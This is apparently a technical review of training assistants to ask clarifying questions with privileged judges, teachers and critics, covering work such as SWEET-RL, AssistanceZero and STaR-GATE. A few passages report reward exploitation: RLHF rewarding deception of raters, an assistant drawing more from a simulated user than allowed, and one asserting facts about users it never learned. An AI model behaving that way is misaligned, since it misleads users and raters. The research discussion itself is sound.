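A teacher is useful mainly because it gives so much guidance. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit about an answer of a thousand tokens. A critic can spread that credit over the tokens, but a teacher gives a probability for every possible token at each position. It can do so even when every attempt fails and GRPO gets no learning signal. With a hint, a teacher can also produce successes that the student would never have reached alone.

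A teacher only has to indicate what it would have written in the student's place, so it can also use feedback on the student's finished answer, which a critic must not use.

But the teacher also changes the objective. If its choices depend on facts the student can't recover, more episodes only make the student better at the wrong behaviour, whereas they average out the noise from a poor baseline. Teachers therefore suit maths, code and other tasks where the student could in principle work out the hidden information, but they are risky where the student has to gather it from its environment.

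There is little direct evidence on whether a privileged teacher or a privileged critic works better when both are possible. The critic ended up performing better in the robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues, but the language-model studies compare their teachers only with ordinary reinforcement learning or plain imitation.

One compromise is to have the student imitate a teacher first and then train it with reinforcement learning. This can be a problem for assistants that need to ask questions, because a student that has copied an all-knowing teacher almost never asks. When reinforcement learning begins, the student has almost no examples from which to learn that asking leads to higher reward.

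## Judges that know the user's unstated goal

A judge that knows the user's goal can compare the assistant's final output with what the user wanted, without prescribing how the assistant learns the goal. Giving the same knowledge to a teacher is less useful, because the teacher never needs to ask about the goal and so its students don't learn to ask. In POMDP terms, the goal is the hidden state. The reward depends on it, but the assistant observes only the conversation.

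### What a question is worth

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat asking as a problem about the value of information, an idea from decision theory. Let $U(y)$ be the usefulness of an outcome $y$ to the user, and $h$ the conversation so far. The value of asking question $a$, which will bring an answer $o$, is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

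The first term is the best outcome the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best it can expect now.

In the ask-or-guess example, the expected reward is 1 with the user's answer and 0.5 without it, so the question is worth 0.5. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking leaves an advantage of 0.4. If the opening message made A 80% likely, guessing A would earn 0.8 on average and the question would be worth only 0.2, still more than the penalty. At 90%, asking and guessing would earn the same expected reward.

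The user's answer to a clarifying question has value only if it could change what the assistant delivers. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more. The request doesn't mention the catalogue, so the assistant has to predict what matters before it asks.

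The expected outcome after one answer is also the expected outcome before the next question, so when the values of successive questions are added, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based reward shaping. The total is the expected outcome at the end minus the expected outcome from the request alone. An assistant that makes good use of the answers therefore maximizes the total value of its questions by maximizing the final outcome, and nobody has to score the questions individually.

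### Why the judge needs the goal

As noted earlier, a judge that accepts any plausible result gives a reward of 1 for guessing and 0.9 for asking. Under this judge, the assistant's best expected reward is already 1 before it asks, so no question can raise it. Giving the user's goal to a critic instead of the judge wouldn't change that.

The judge doesn't have to be perfect, though. If it detects a wrong guess only a fraction $d$ of the time, guessing earns an average reward of $1 - 0.5d$, so asking is better once $d$ exceeds 0.2. The judge has to be more reliable when wrong guesses are rarer. If the assistant guesses right 80% of the time, guessing earns $1 - 0.2d$, and asking is better only if the judge catches more than half of the wrong guesses.

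The judge also has to wait until later in the conversation to score the assistant. If it scores only the first reply, a guess earns 0.5 on average and a question earns nothing, even though the judge knows the goal. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code with extra steps the user didn't request, and another first asks about the user's preferences. A language-model judge that rated the replies for helpfulness preferred the code, although its prompt included the user's intent. A test of the code gave both replies zero, because the first was wrong and the second contained no solution yet. The question scored clearly higher when the researchers simulated the next few turns and evaluated the outcomes.

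### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of this situation. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows. The person's policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$ can use the goal, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R(a_R \mid h)$ has only the history. Both try to maximize the average of

$$\sum_t R(s_t,\, a_{H,t},\, a_{R,t};\, \theta)$$

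If the person's way of acting is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP in which $\theta$ is part of the hidden state. The ask-or-guess example is a game of this kind, with a user who always answers truthfully.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to produce replies that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so that method can reward deception. Rating one reply at a time also discourages the assistant from asking questions. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, regardless of what the person thinks of the result.

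The idea dates from the 2010s, but researchers had solved only toy versions with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and only the person can see the plan. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it moves the building further from it. The two can't chat, so the assistant has to learn from what the person builds and which of the assistant's blocks the person removes.

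PPO failed to train a useful assistant for this task. A simulated builder working alone on unfamiliar houses completed 70.8% of the plan on average and placed or removed 200 blocks. An assistant trained with standard PPO contributed nothing. The best PPO variant, which had a modified reward and an extra training signal for placing the right blocks, built 7.2% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noisy reward, which also depends on what the builder does. Most of the blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learns to stop placing them.

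AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. A single network takes the history as input and produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, a prediction of the return, a prediction of the person's next action, and probabilities for the type of block at each position in the plan. Like the chess and Go program AlphaZero, AssistanceZero then plans by simulating many sequences of moves and favouring those that turn out well.

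To score a simulated move, the program averages the reward over the predicted plans. If the predicted probability of stone at a position is 70%, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, placing it loses 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

During training, the plan also serves as the correct answer for the network's predictions, so the network learns the belief directly. This use doesn't fit the four roles of critic, judge, teacher and simulated user. The part of the network that predicts the return is a critic, but its only input is the history.

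Working with the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house. The builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed 79.8% of the plan. The assistant needed planning only in training, and did equally well with the search switched off afterwards.

The assistants did worst when they trained with simulated people that had been trained only to maximize reward. Those simulated people completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. The best simulated partner combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, and it built at nearly human speed.

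Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with sixteen people. Each participant practised building one house, then built it four more times: alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and participants did not know which assistant was which. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, because ratings of single Minecraft moves would mean little, so it doesn't test the central claim against that method.

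For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating messages as actions and written task descriptions as goals. One language model would play a person with a given task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that convinced the simulated person without completing the task would still get little reward. For coding, they suggest using tests as the goal and hiding some even from the simulated person, so that the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the person would miss. This would work for real bugs, but if a hidden test required some arbitrary wording, the assistant couldn't learn about it by asking. OpenAI found tests with this problem in SWE-bench.

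### Requests with known gaps

Pranav M R and colleagues built something close to this proposal for an assistant that helps people describe images. They started from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed descriptions written by people, and turned each description into a training conversation:

1. A language model splits the description into at least 20 separate details. It gives each one an importance weight between 0 and 1 and writes a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
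2. The program draws a number from 1 to 15 and hides that many details, choosing important ones more often.
3. A language model writes a short request that contains all the remaining details and none of the hidden ones.
4. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the request and asks questions one at a time.
5. A simulated user with the full description replies. Its instructions are to answer truthfully, give one detail at a time, volunteer nothing and deflect open-ended questions.
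6. The assistant writes a full description of the image it thinks the user wants.
7. A judge goes through the checks for the hidden details and decides whether the assistant's description states or clearly implies each one.

The reward is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovers:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} c_i(y)\,w_i}{\sum_{i \in D} w_i}$$

Here $D$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is a detail's weight, and $c_i(y)$ is 1 if description $y$ passes its check and 0 otherwise. One test request concerns a yellow caution sign and leaves out eight details with a total weight of 5.4. If the assistant recovers the horse and buggy on the sign (0.9), the sign's black outline (0.7) and the blue sky (0.7), the weighted reward is 2.3/5.4, or about 0.43. Training counted all details equally, which would give 3/8, or 0.375. Weighting made little difference, since both versions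 ranked every evaluation in the same order.

The judge sees only the check and the final description, so a polite or thorough-looking conversation gets no credit by itself, and a lucky guess still gets credit.

For each training update, the program draws 8 requests and runs 32 conversations about each. The assistant asks one question per hidden detail, although it doesn't know how many there are. As in GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of the 32 conversations. Details that are easy to guess from the request turn up in most conversations and raise the average, so the assistant gets little credit for them and more for asking good questions.

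There is no learned critic. Only the judge and the simulated user receive the hidden details. In a successful conversation, a wasted question gets as much credit as a useful one.

### What the assistant learned

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with patient users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point. On 78 new requests, the average shares of hidden details recovered were:

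| Questions | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One per hidden detail, all answered | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

The assistant trained with patient users was no better at guessing what people usually want (first row), so nearly all of its improvement came from the conversation. The untrained assistant asked the same number of questions but gained only 13 percentage points from them.

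Training with impatient users didn't make the assistant better at handling them. When the simulated users in the test could stop early, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

The assistants were worse at deciding when to stop. In another test, they could ask up to two questions per hidden detail and chose when to stop. With patient users, the two trained versions asked 1.9 and 4.8 fewer questions on average than when the number was fixed. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the tests, and asking fewer questions was enough to explain the loss. The assistants probably stopped early because the number of questions was fixed during training, so no reward depended on the decision to continue.

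The trained assistants also wrote questions that were 22 to 37 words longer on average in the tests with a fixed number of questions, although they were prompted to ask a short one. The simulated user's answers grew by 7 to 10 words. The reward did not discourage this, since it included no penalty for asking questions or for the user's reading time.

An audit of the simulated user's answers clarifies what the longer questions did. For the version trained with patient users, only 18% of the hidden details in the answers came from questions about that specific detail, while 81% came from questions that only named the topic. Although the simulated user was instructed to give one detail at a time, 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details. Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistant did not simply exploit the simulated user, because only 1% of the details were volunteered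 without a question about the topic. That conclusion is fair, but the assistant did learn to ask broad questions, and the simulated user revealed more in response to them than its instructions allowed.

### The trial with 76 people

The researchers then ran a preregistered trial, publishing their plan before collecting data, to compare the untrained assistant with the one trained with patient users. Seventy-six people completed six rounds each, three with each assistant in random order, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image generator, aiming to reproduce the photograph as closely as possible. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. The system generated an image only after the questions ended. The researchers departed from their plan only by relaxing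 the cutoff for session length from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three participants.

The measure of success was how similar the results were to the original photograph and its description, calculated with a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. The gains in the table are the final result's improvement over the participant's first prompt, or over an image generated from it.

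| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description to description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens written by the assistant, including reasoning | 5,563 | 2,698 |

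The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains and asked people fewer questions. Comparing generated images with the reference description gave a similar result. With both assistants, however, the final descriptions matched the photograph slightly less well than the first prompts did, although the loss was smaller with the trained one.

After adjusting for the number of answers and the photograph, the trained assistant's lead was 0.034 for descriptions and 0.014 for images. The lead was clear in rounds with three to five answers and not significant in rounds with none or one, which again suggests that the questions produced it. But the lead for descriptions was much smaller than the corresponding lead in simulation, which was 0.157. One reason may be that real participants left less out of their first prompts, which had a median length of 74 words.

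With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions but read and wrote 37% more words in total, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Rounds were 94 seconds shorter on average, but only because people gave two fewer answers and each answer added about 46 seconds. With the same number of answers, the estimated difference in time was 2 seconds, with a standard error of 31.

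It isn't clear why people stopped sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that users stop once they feel they have communicated enough. Long questions may also have tired them. The trial measured neither satisfaction nor mental effort, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The untrained assistant tended to ask questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one more often asked what the background or scene should include. Participants responded in full sentences and hedged less. Each answer provides more information, but the user seems to take on part of the job of deciding what matters, which the value-of-information approach was meant to give to the assistant. A penalty for every word the user reads or writes might produce a different style of question.

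The task was also unusually well suited to broad questions. Participants could describe the photograph in front of them, whereas someone planning a trip or an essay may not have a complete idea of what they want. The trial compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether a better prompt could have produced much of the same benefit.

### Where other systems put the goal

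Earlier systems hid the goal from the assistant too, but they differed in who else received it and in what the judge scored.

| System | What the simulated user knows | What the judge knows | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranav M R and colleagues | The full description | Checks for the hidden details | The final description |
| CollabLLM | The target document or problem | The reference answer | Where a reply leads over the next turns |
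| UserRL, vague requests | The vague request only | The list of missing details | Each question that covers a missing detail |
| UserRL, guessing game | The answer | The answer | A correct guess |
| STaR-GATE | The user's persona | A reply written with access to the persona | Making that reply more probable |

CollabLLM gives its simulated user the target and instructs the user to reveal it gradually, being vague and sometimes mistaken, as a real person would. To score a reply, CollabLLM simulates up to two further turns several times and averages the results. The average is a sampled estimate of $Q(h,s,a)$, with the goal as the hidden state $s$, so a question gets credit for the better answer that follows. ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative programming and design tasks, also gives its simulated user the finished solution.

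The reward combines closeness to the reference answer, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. The rating directly rewards relevant questions, so it is unclear from the experiments how often the model would have asked them if the reward had depended only on the user's goal. On a separate test, the share of ambiguous questions to which the model responded with a question rose from 16% to 53%. But it also asked some unnecessary questions, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

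Even so, in a writing study with 201 participants, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison model, and the work took 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information it already had.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes eight different training environments. In the one for vague requests, the simulated user isn't given the list of missing details and makes up natural-sounding preferences. The judge has the list and gives a reward of up to 1 for a question about an important missing detail, less 0.2 for every additional detail the same question covers. This rule penalizes the broad questions that Pranav M R and colleagues' reward encouraged. It also rewards asking about an important detail whether or not the assistant uses the answer. Qian and colleagues used this environment only for testing, so the effect of training on such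 a rule remains unknown.

In the guessing game, the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to find out what the user is thinking of, and only a correct guess earns a reward. Across the environments, training collapsed when each turn got credit only for its own immediate reward, because useful questions then got no credit. Training worked best when every turn in a conversation shared the credit and successes counted for more the earlier they came.

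Qian and colleagues also found that their models improved much more when first trained to imitate example conversations. This is consistent with the difficulty, noted earlier, of training assistants that almost never ask questions.

The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate in the guessing game rose from 56% with the simulated user to 78% with real people, because people offered hints that the simulated user did not. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that this test had only five participants. But real users are often vague, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments. The survey describes a method that rewrites precise requests into vague ones for training. The resulting assistant learned to ask questions only when necessary.

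Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison between a judge and a teacher in *STaR-GATE*. They had GPT-4 write 110 personas and then answer everyday requests with a persona in view, to get a well-informed reply for each pair of persona and request. The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model, never saw the persona. It held ten conversations about each request with a simulated user who had been given the persona. The researchers kept the conversation that made the well-informed reply most probable according to the original model, and fine-tuned the assistant on its questions from that conversation and its own final answer.

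After two rounds, GPT-4, which could see the persona, preferred the new assistant's answers to the original's in 72% of cases. Training on the questions alone made the assistant worse, because it lost the ability to answer and only asked more questions.

Andukuri and colleagues then kept the same method of choosing conversations but trained the assistant to write GPT-4's well-informed reply instead of its own answer. The reply had been a standard for judging conversations, and it now became a teacher's demonstration, much like the Oracle replies that Wang and colleagues use. The preference rate first fell and then settled at 50%, no better than before training. The assistant had learned to state facts about the user that the conversation had never revealed.

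## Turn-by-turn critics that see the finished solution

A judge that scores only the final result doesn't show which parts of a conversation led to the score. If an assistant asks nine questions and then writes a program that passes every test, GRPO gives the question that mattered most no more credit than the other eight. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Useful questions do stand out, but only after many conversations. If a question raises the chance of success from 30% to 40%, an experimenter needs about 350 conversations with it and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Training never allows such a clean comparison, because the same question rarely comes up twice in the same situation.

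Questions are also easy to misjudge in hindsight. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, distinguishes bad decisions from turns where the agent lacked facts it could not have obtained, and from turns it rightly spent gathering information. Most current methods do not make these distinctions.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a model that has access to the finished solution when it scores each turn.

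### ColBench

Zhou and colleagues built ColBench, a benchmark for conversations in which an assistant and a simulated user make something together. The simulated user has a finished reference version, while the assistant gets only a short description.

In the backend programming task, the assistant writes a Python function of up to 50 lines. It starts with the function's name, its inputs and a general description that leaves out details such as how to treat unusual cases. The simulated user sees the reference code and answers questions briefly, but must not write code. After at most ten rounds, the assistant submits its function, which earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

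In web design, the assistant writes a page of about 100 lines of HTML. It can submit a draft in every round, and the simulated user compares the draft with the reference page and describes the differences. An image model computes the reward, which is the similarity between images of the two pages. Guessing is less risky here than in programming, because a wrong draft brings feedback instead of ending the conversation.

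Each task has 10,000 training examples. The test sets contain 1,000 programming problems and 500 web pages.

Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained, solved 6.9% of the benchmark's programming problems when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask questions first.

### How SWEET-RL works

SWEET-RL learns from recorded conversations because new ones with real people would be expensive. For programming, the recordings are 15,000 conversations between a simulated user and the 8-billion-parameter model before SWEET-RL training. Training has two stages.

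The first stage trains the scorer. The program takes two conversations about the same task and labels the one with the higher reward as chosen and the other as rejected. The scorer is a language model that receives the conversation so far, $h$, the assistant's next reply, $a$, and the reference solution, $c$. Its score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(h,a,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^l \mid h, a^{<l}, c)}{p_0(a^l \mid h, a^{<l}, c)}$$

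Here $p_\theta$ is the scorer's probability for each token and $p_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model it started as. If training has made every token of a question 1.5 times as probable, the question scores log 1.5, or about 0.41, whatever its length. The scorer learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(h_t^+,a_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_t A_\theta(h_t^-,a_t^-,c)\right)$$

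where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a plus marks the chosen conversation, a minus marks the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets the scale. This raises the total score of the successful conversation above that of the failed one. No one labels individual turns. The scorer has to find out which kinds of reply tend to appear in successful conversations about a given solution.

Zhou and colleagues justify this with a cancellation similar to the one in potential-based reward shaping. The true advantages in a conversation add up to its total reward minus its starting value, and two conversations about the same task have the same starting value. The proof assumes that the user always responds the same way to a given reply. A language model playing the user can respond differently each time, so the scores partly reflect luck.

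The second stage trains the policy:

1. At each turn of the recorded conversations, the policy writes 16 candidate replies without seeing the reference.
2. The scorer, which sees the reference, ranks them.
3. The program picks one reply at random from the top half as chosen and one from the bottom half as rejected.
4. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, raises the policy's probability for the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

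The DPO loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta'\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid h)}-\beta'\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid h)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and $\beta'$ controls how far the policy moves away from it.

Zhou and colleagues call the scorer a critic, but in the second stage it acts as a judge, because the policy is trained to write whatever the scorer ranks highly. *Le Critique* draws the same contrast with its own critic, which serves as a baseline. The guarantee for baselines therefore does not cover SWEET-RL.

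### What the reference solution added

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the successful conversations. Multi-turn DPO applies the DPO loss to whole conversations, without scoring individual turns. The win rate is the share of web pages that came closer to the reference than GPT-4o's pages did.

| Training | Programming: tests passed | Programming: problems solved | Web design: similarity | Web design: win rate |
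|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 22.4% | 72.4 | 33.8% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 40.9% | 28.2% | 75.2 | 38.6% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 48.0% | 34.4% | 76.9 | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8% | 40.4% | 77.7 | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference | 44.0% | 31.2% | – | – |

In the last row, SWEET-RL without the reference solution did worse than multi-turn DPO, which has no separate scorer. Scoring each turn therefore helped only when the scorer could see the solution.

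The 6-point lead over multi-turn DPO is unlikely to come from the choice of test problems, since there were 1,000 of them, but the paper's table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. The web-design evidence is weaker, with a lead of 5.4 points on 500 pages and similarity scores less than one point apart.

With these results, an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o in early 2025, which solved 40.4% of the programming problems, and beat o1-mini, which solved 30.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced both OpenAI models, so the comparison is now only of historical interest.

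SWEET-RL also helped a larger model. Llama-3.1-70B solved 35.0% of the problems before fine-tuning, 41.8% after multi-turn DPO and 45.6% after SWEET-RL, even though the recorded conversations came from the smaller model. Rejection fine-tuning lowered its score to 31.9%, probably because it taught the larger model to copy a weaker model word for word.

The method was sensitive to how the scorer computed its scores. When Zhou and colleagues left out the division by $L$, the policy's replies kept getting shorter and it solved only 3.6% of the problems. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that most tokens had slightly negative scores. At −0.02 per token, a 50-token reply scores −1 and a 10-token reply scores −0.2, so the shorter reply gets the higher score regardless of its content. With a newly added output layer in place of the log-probabilities, the policy solved 36.2% of the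 problems.

The scorer also needs data. With 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than multi-turn DPO, and it overtook only with more.

The trained assistant asked more questions before it answered, but in one printed transcript they didn't get it the figure it needed. The task was to write a program that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe, and the reference code required an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25. The trained assistant asked about the ratio repeatedly. The simulated user, which had the code, kept replying that it wasn't sure of the figure, and the final program left the ratio out. The untrained assistant learned the figure with its second message, though it still got the program wrong.

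### Averaging privileged scores and ranking by them

Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof of a version of the asymmetric policy gradient theorem, under which a scorer may see information the policy lacks. But SWEET-RL ranks replies by their privileged scores and then discards the scores, rather than computing the policy gradient. The following test of whether ranking is equally safe is original to this reference.

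In the ask-or-guess example, a scorer that knows the user's goal and makes no errors gives these values:

| First reply | User wants A | User wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guess A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on the averages learns to ask, because asking leads by 0.4. The rankings don't favour asking. When the user wants A, guessing A ranks first, asking second and guessing B last. When the user wants B, the two guesses swap places. Asking beats each guess with one kind of user and loses to it with the other, so all three options win exactly half their comparisons.

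For a pair of replies $a$ and $b$, where $a$ wins a share $w$ of the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta'\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_0(a\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(b\mid h)}{\pi_0(b\mid h)}\right]=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $w$ at one half, the right-hand side is zero and the two replies keep their original relative probabilities. A policy that starts out choosing each of the three replies a third of the time therefore continues to do so, and earns (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.63. Choosing from the top and bottom halves of 16 candidates doesn't change this, because asking always ranks in the middle and is equally likely to land in either half. An assistant that starts out asking 5% of the time and splits its guesses evenly continues to earn 0.52.

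When one goal is more common, ranking can favor the action that earns less on average. If 80% of users want A, guessing A earns an average of 0.8 and asking earns 0.9, but guessing A beats asking in 80% of the comparisons. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, the value in the paper, the loss is lowest for a policy that guesses A almost every time. The same reversal happens whenever the more common goal has a probability between 50% and 90%.

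A policy gradient with the same scorer gets this right because it averages the advantages over both kinds of user, so each loss counts in proportion to its size. A ranking gives the large loss from a wrong guess no more weight than the small loss from asking when a guess would have been right.

In one of the paper's tests, Zhou and colleagues had a fixed assistant write several candidate replies at each turn and used different scorers to choose among them. SWEET-RL's scorer improved the results most, and much more than the same scorer without the reference. But a scorer with access to the solution can pick out a lucky guess. With 16 candidates from the policy in the example above, at least one guess is right 99.8% of the time, so the selected replies earn almost 1, while no assistant without access to the goal can earn more than 0.9. Good results in this test therefore don't prove that a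 scorer with the reference would train the assistant well.

### The link to voting

This is a known problem in learning from human preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when comparisons depend on a fact hidden from the model being trained. The fact might be a student's family income, which affects whether the student wants to hear about grants for poorer families. The paper proves that standard preference training in this setting ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of comparisons an option wins. Fitting a model to numerical scores instead recovers the average score. In SWEET-RL, the hidden fact is the reference solution.

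*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example for DPO. Nine users in ten slightly prefer the second of two responses, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The tenth finds the second response offensive, valuing it at −10 and the first at 0.5. The second response has a lower average value (−0.1 versus 0.5), but DPO favours it because it wins more comparisons.

More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always pick the best available model. Repeating comparisons partly solves the problem when people are the judges. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeating a comparison with the same user and task shows how large the difference is, since people choose less consistently when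 two options are close. A fixed scorer ranks the same replies the same way every time, so repeating the comparison wouldn't show how large the difference is.

One could average SWEET-RL's scores over several possible solutions before ranking, but that might not be enough, because the scorer was trained only on which of two conversations did better, not by how much. If all pairs are equally common in the ask-or-guess example, the natural fit puts asking halfway between a right guess and a wrong one, so averaging over the two goals again gives a tie between asking and guessing. The averages are sound only if the scores measure expected reward. Zhou and colleagues trained such a scorer to predict the chance of success, but it generalised poorly. In one case it assigned a 97% chance of success to a confusingly worded reply on the second of ten turns.

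### Why SWEET-RL can still gain

SWEET-RL clearly improved the assistant, so the conditions in ColBench must be kinder than those in the example. There are several likely reasons.

ColBench does not penalize questions. If the example had no penalty either, asking would earn a reward of 1, tie with a right guess and still beat a wrong one. With ties broken at random, asking would win 75% of its comparisons, and DPO would push the agent strongly towards asking.

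Lucky guesses are also rare when a task has many missing details. With ten equally likely goals, a guess is right one time in ten, so asking beats guessing 90% of the time, even with a 0.1 penalty for asking. The untrained model succeeds 6.9% of the time without conversation, which suggests that programming in ColBench is closer to this case than to a choice between two goals.

Many of the 16 candidates are presumably questions too, and the reference is a good guide to which question matters. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the scorer preferred a reply asking whether a list could contain duplicates, which mattered for that function. Such a question could be the best one for every solution that fits the conversation so far, and then ranking and averaging would agree.

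They also agree when the history determines the solution. In the Sudoku experiments of *Le Critique*, only one completed grid fits each puzzle, so there are no other solutions to average over. The ranking problem arises only when several solutions remain possible and the best reply differs between them.

A critic that sees the finished solution could still reward lucky guesses on small decisions in ColBench. Near the end of a conversation, the assistant may be unsure only whether a function should return an empty list or an error. With two plausible options, the critic will often rank code that happens to guess right above a question asking which one the user wants. The assistant would then learn to guess the more common convention. The published results don't show whether this happens.

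### An experiment that would check

To check this directly, researchers could take recorded ColBench conversations and write several reference programs that fit everything said so far. For each candidate reply, they would then continue the conversation many times, giving the simulated user a different one of these programs each time. The average success rate would be the reply's value to an assistant that doesn't know which program is right. Comparing these averages with SWEET-RL's ranking would show how often SWEET-RL ranks a lucky assumption above a better question.

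PROVER, the method from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), already uses parts of this design. A judge picks the part of an episode that seems decisive, and the method measures its advantage by running new continuations from that point. Zhang shows that comparing two continuations gives an unbiased estimate if both start from the same complete state and otherwise run under the same conditions. These requirements are easier to meet in ColBench than for most agents, because a programming conversation has little state beyond its text and the reference.

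The second half of the experiment would train two policies on the same candidates, one with rankings under a single reference and the other with rankings by average success. Researchers could vary the number of plausible programs and the penalty for asking a question. The calculation above predicts the largest difference with two programs and a small penalty, and almost none with many programs. If the two policies performed equally well even with two programs, the problem would matter less in practice than the calculation suggests.

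### Turn-level credit since SWEET-RL

Several methods from 2026 give credit to single turns without a scorer that reads the solution. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a turn if the user's response to it changes what the assistant does next. The method computes the probability of the assistant's actual next message twice, once with the user's response in the history and once with the text "No information found" in place of that response. The average difference in log-probability per token is the turn's information gain.

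If the assistant in the ask-or-guess example would otherwise deliver A or B with equal probability, the user's answer raises the probability of the right delivery from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69. A guess ends the conversation and gains nothing, even if it is correct. But information gain also rewards answers that change the next message without improving the result. Kong and colleagues therefore add it to the ordinary reward and give it less weight when the conversations in a group differ in success. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 15.3% of the ColBench programming problems before training, 28.5% after training on information gain alone, and 43.9% after training with the full method.

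With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best competing training method. GPT-4.1 scored 40.3% without training on the task. These numbers are slightly higher than SWEET-RL's, but Kong and colleagues used different models and a different simulated user and didn't test SWEET-RL, so we can't conclude from this which method is better. The results do show that an assistant can learn this task well without a scorer that sees the reference.

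*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of privileged information, a label that the simulated user attaches to each message and the assistant never sees. The label is +1 when the user confirms something or reveals a requested fact, and −1 when the user challenges a solution, asks for clarification or changes the goal. The training system assigns this value to whatever the assistant did since the user's previous message, and adds it to the credit for the final outcome.

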